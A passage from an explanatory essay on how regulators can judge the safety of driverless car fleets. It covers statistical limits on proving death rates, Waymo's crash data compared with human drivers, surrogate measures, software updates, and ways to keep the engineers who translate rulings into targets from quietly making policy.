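| 0.4 (the regulator's ceiling) | 750 million | 1.2 billion |
| 0.1 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 0 | No mileage is enough | Already disproved |

No amount of driving can prove that the system meets the city's target of zero deaths. After a billion miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 3 deaths per billion miles.

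Even if a fleet meets the ceiling, proving it may also take a long time. Design B drives a billion miles a year and kills an average of 3 people. After one year with 3 deaths, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 7.8 deaths a year, nearly double the ceiling of 4. If it continued to cause 3 deaths a year, it would take about 12 years to show that its average was below 4. A regulator that demanded this proof before launch would never get it, because the fleet has to operate to produce the evidence. The regulator therefore has to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which is another choice about risk that a translator might make without asking.

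### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless miles, with 271.3 million through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
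| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo also reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 that human drivers would have had. This should reassure people who worry that robotaxis shift risk to pedestrians.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. For reportable crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did 4% worse in Austin, where the sample was small.

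To get these figures, the IIHS researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, because robotaxi companies must report even slight contact. They kept only 22% of 736 incidents. Including more would have raised Waymo's crash rate. But Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so the researchers would have had to count about three times as many Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

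The choice of which roads and drivers to compare matters more. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with all drivers answers the natural question of how they change present safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel. That defence is fair, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo meets Britain's "careful and competent" standard.

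Koopman's main objection concerns deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he calculated that Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no worse than the average American driver, which would take about 20 years at 50,000 paid rides a week. He also called its claims to be saving lives hype. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and it added 50 million miles between its last two reports. The 20-year estimate is therefore out of date, and Waymo is close to 300 million miles.

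The rest of his objection stands. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. If only the motorcyclist's death in September 2025 counted, the limit would be about 1.7. The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries is very strong, and it's reasonable to think they also reduce deaths, but the death count alone does not yet prove it.

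### Surrogate measures and software updates

The case for relying on injuries is that they are common enough to measure. At 1 death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have killed about 3 people over Waymo's mileage, too few for a useful comparison. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, while Waymo had about 3. Luck cannot plausibly explain that difference. If deaths fell in proportion to serious crashes, Waymo's death rate would be about a twentieth of the human rate.

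However, that proportion might not hold. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, so their remaining crashes are a different mix. Those crashes are probably less deadly because of low speeds, but a rare fault at high speed could kill people without first causing many minor injuries as a warning. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes motorways, so we can't assume the results apply there.

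A surrogate measure needs more caution the further removed it is from death. Hard braking is far more frequent than injury, so it provides useful data within days. But an operator can reduce hard braking by making cars brake less, even when they should brake. A translator should therefore check regularly that a surrogate still predicts the harm it stands for, and avoid rewarding engineers for the surrogate alone.

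Software updates raise a separate difficulty because earlier versions drove the past miles. Koopman points out that his calculation assumed updates never introduce a new fault, which he considers unrealistic. Suppose Waymo released a substantially new version every 50 million miles and each had to be proven safe using only its own miles. Driving those miles without a death would show only that a version's rate was below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, so no version would drive far enough to pass.

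Discarding the whole record would be excessive because most updates change only part of the software, developers can replay old situations to test the new version, and a company that has improved its cars many times has given some evidence about how it tests them. A reasonable compromise is to use the long record to judge the company and the general design, and surrogates to monitor each new version. At Waymo's usual rate, 50 million miles would bring about 34 injury crashes. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 67, and the company would notice well before driving that far. Surrogates are therefore better for detecting that a fleet has become more dangerous than for proving that it meets a ceiling on deaths.

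Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before it goes out, using its own approval process and safety case rather than its public crash record. The public can see the results of past decisions but is less able to judge the standard behind the next one. Infobae reports that IIHS president David Harkey considers the current data collection system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

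### Keeping translators from making policy

Translators will always have some discretion, since no ruling can specify every label and threshold. A written record of their assumptions makes that discretion visible. For each assumption, the translator could note the alternatives, the reason for the choice, who approved it and what would change if it were wrong. Campos and colleagues recommend a similar register of risks that lists each risk's named owner, its estimated level before and after safeguards, and the indicators that trigger action. The assumptions that could change the choice of design should come first, because readers could easily miss them in a register with 2,000 entries.

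The people who made the decision should also sign off on worked cases before launch. A regulator might study 30 situations, including a child chasing a ball, a cyclist in a narrow lane and an ambulance behind a stopped car, and see what the system does in each and why. Worked cases can reveal misunderstandings that are hard to spot in a formula, but whoever translates the decision into the system can avoid the awkward cases if they pick all of them. The pedestrians' association and other parties should choose some, and the developer should keep some out of training so that the car can't just be trained to pass them.

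Independent reviewers catch errors that the translator has an incentive to overlook. Campos and colleagues propose separating the managers who decide about risk from the executive who challenges them, having internal auditors report to the board, and bringing in outside specialists where the company lacks expertise. Reviewers need access to the labels and instructions as well as the final scores, because a model can score perfectly against a badly chosen label. An outside reviewer whom the developer pays and can replace may still hesitate to criticise, so for systems that endanger the public, a regulator should choose the reviewer or at least approve the choice.

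Finally, each decision needs a date for revision. Developers need enough notice to redesign their systems, and they may object that frequent reviews would make the target unpredictable. A fixed schedule gives them that notice, while a short list of triggers can bring a review forward, such as a new type of road, a major software change or a serious crash that the scenarios did not include. The list should also include growth in mileage, since a larger fleet can exceed a yearly ceiling even if its software has not changed.
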